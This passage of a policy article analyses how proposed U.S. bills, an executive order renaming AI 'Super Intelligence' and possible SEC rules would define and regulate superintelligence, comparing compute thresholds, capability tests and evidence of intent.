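The 2025 bill would set up a government testing programme rather than ban superintelligence. According to the bill's text as published by the U.S. Congress, the programme is meant to give lawmakers evidence on which to base regulation. Developers who deployed advanced AI without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Testers would study how close systems were to superintelligence, and the government would prepare options for the most extreme cases, including nationalisation. A vague definition is less of a problem here than in a criminal ban, because testers who disagree about whether a system is superintelligent can report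 the disagreement, whereas a jury has to convict or acquit.

### "Super Intelligence" as the official name for AI

At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump said that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. A week later he made "Super Intelligence" the official term with Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence." *15 U.S.C. § 9401* defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, for objectives that people have set. An ordinary spam filter that learns from examples fits this definition well, so the federal government can now officially call it Super Intelligence. People give the filter the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox, and it predicts whether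 each message is junk and decides where the message goes.

This explains how Trump and Casar could disagree about superintelligence while meaning different things by it. Trump told the United Nations that "We will only encourage superintelligence", and Casar replied that experts were warning it could kill countless people. The definition Trump's order adopted covers better spam filters, but it has no upper limit, so it also covers much more powerful systems. Casar's concern therefore remains even when the terms are clear.

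The science adviser's proposal for a new legal definition was due on 28 November. That day, Trump announced that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' report on the announcement, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), does not mention a new definition.

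The SEC, which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, could issue guidance or question companies that kept writing "AI" in their filings. A binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking and a cost-benefit analysis. Companies could also sue, arguing that forcing them to use the government's preferred words violates the First Amendment. The SEC can define terms and treat a confusing alternative as misleading, but doing so here could easily make filings more confusing, because investors would find it harder to distinguish a company that filters email from one trying to build a machine far beyond human ability.

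Changing the statutory definition of AI could affect other legislation that borrows it, including a draft bill from Sen. Blackburn's office. If Congress replaced the definition with one that described superintelligence, laws that relied on it could stop applying to the AI people use now. Changing only the name would leave those laws working as before, but "superintelligence" would have no technical meaning in them.

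On the day he signed the order, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. Companies can sign such a document without agreeing on which systems are superintelligent, because there is no penalty for misclassifying a system.

### A test that works before the system exists

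A philosopher can define superintelligence by what it could do and wait to see whether any machine fits, but a ban on development has to apply earlier, when the system is only a plan, some chips and training data. If the authorities can't act until a machine has demonstrably outperformed everyone, the ban has already failed. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair notice of what it forbids. A researcher facing 20 years in prison could reasonably ask how to tell, before a training run, whether the resulting system would exceed humans in most domains.

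Nuclear rules partly avoid this problem by controlling a measurable material. Uranium counts as highly enriched once at least 20% of it is the isotope uranium-235, whatever its owner intends to do with it. A computation threshold works similarly. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that capacity, reaching 10²⁵ operations would take one chip almost 800 years, or 10,000 chips about a month. A company would plan a run of that size in advance, and an inspector could check the plans against its chips and electricity bills.

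The threshold is a poor measure of ability, though. Outside estimates put the computation used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the bill's limit would have covered a model that scored 27 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI scale. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, in four years a developer could match a present-day 10²⁵ model with about 120 of those chips running for a month.

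The bill would let the head of the new department adjust the threshold each year, but whether to raise or lower it depends on what the threshold is for. The department would have to cut it by about two-thirds a year to keep covering the same level of ability, and that would eventually bring universities and small companies under rules meant for a few giant developers. If the aim is to cover only the largest training runs, the threshold would have to rise about fourfold a year, which would exempt systems that had seemed dangerous enough to pause a year before.

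Capability tests address the danger more directly, but a developer usually has to build a model before anyone can test it. Regulators could reduce this problem by testing smaller models first and by pausing long training runs at intervals to test the unfinished model. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from much smaller models, which suggests that developers could also forecast some test results. Forecasts are less reliable for abilities that no smaller model has, and those abilities are the most relevant to a ban on superintelligence.

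Testers would also have to decide which version of a system to test. GPT-6 Astra has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around it. The summary of 3 September covered any system that "can easily be modified" to show the banned capabilities, so the higher score would be the relevant one. This makes sense for safety because a buyer could make the same modification, but it also makes a developer responsible for improvements that others might discover later.

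The bill's test of danger is even harder to apply directly, because it would be unsafe to let a machine try to overthrow a government. Whether it could succeed also depends on the government's defences. Precursor characteristics are a better test, because testers can measure hacking or help with weapons design separately, in controlled conditions. But a system can have one of these abilities and still be far from able to disempower humanity, so the list works better as a reason for close supervision than as a definition of superintelligence.

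California's law on frontier developers, in the text that Counsel Stack publishes, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This test makes no assumption about how intelligent the system is, and courts have long experience of estimating injuries and costs. "More than 50 people" is also much clearer than "disempower humanity", though someone still has to estimate the risk in advance.

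Lawmakers could also ban the attempt to build superintelligence, using a company's stated goals as evidence. The ban could apply before training began, and Meta, Safe Superintelligence and others have announced the goal publicly. But a company could avoid the ban by calling the same project "advanced assistants". The ban might cover Zuckerberg's personal superintelligence because of its name, but not a rival's more capable system. Trump's order makes names even weaker evidence, since every American AI company is now working on Super Intelligence in the official sense.

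Internal documents would be better evidence of intent than advertising. They matter under the bill's recklessness standard because recklessness in American criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A memo predicting that the next model would pass the limit could help convict the executive who approved the model. That would discourage reckless projects, but it would also give companies a reason not to write such memos, or not to run the tests behind them. Requiring every developer to test and report, as the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would, removes most of the advantage of staying ignorant.

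None of these tests works well alone. Computation is most useful for choosing which projects a regulator should examine before they start, capability tests for deciding whether a project may continue, and evidence of intent for choosing a punishment after a developer has broken a clear rule. The Sanders and Casar bill combines all three to some extent. Its weakest part is the permanent ban, because the heaviest penalties would depend on the phrase "most domains", which neither a developer nor a prosecutor would know how to measure.

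### What each text would cover

| Text and test | System A: superhuman in one field | System B: a leading model of late 2026 | System C: a million fast human-level copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition: significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all tasks | No | No | Only with exceptional copies |
| Bill: exceeds humans across most domains | No | Depends on which humans | Depends on whether speed and numbers count |
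| Bill: could destroy or disempower humanity | No | Unclear | Plausibly |
| Bill: precursor characteristics | In some fields | Probably | Probably |
| Bill: trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | No | Almost certainly | Depends on the original copy |
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

System A shows how far the precursor list is from any definition of general intelligence. The ban wouldn't cover a Go program, but it could cover a protein-design program that also helped to design biological weapons. The protein-design program would probably have used far fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so the pause wouldn't apply to it.

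Whether System B meets the bill's test of ability depends on whom it is compared with. A leading model may well beat the median adult in most domains, which would make it an illegal superintelligence. If the comparison is with the best expert in each domain, System B would probably be legal under that test, although its record of hacking could still bring it under the precursor rule.

A computation threshold could miss System C because it counts only the operations used to train a model, not those used to run it. If the model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the pause would not cover it, or even a million copies of it working together, though the group might be capable of far more than any single model above the limit. To cover System C, a law would also have to limit how much computing power one developer could use to run its models.
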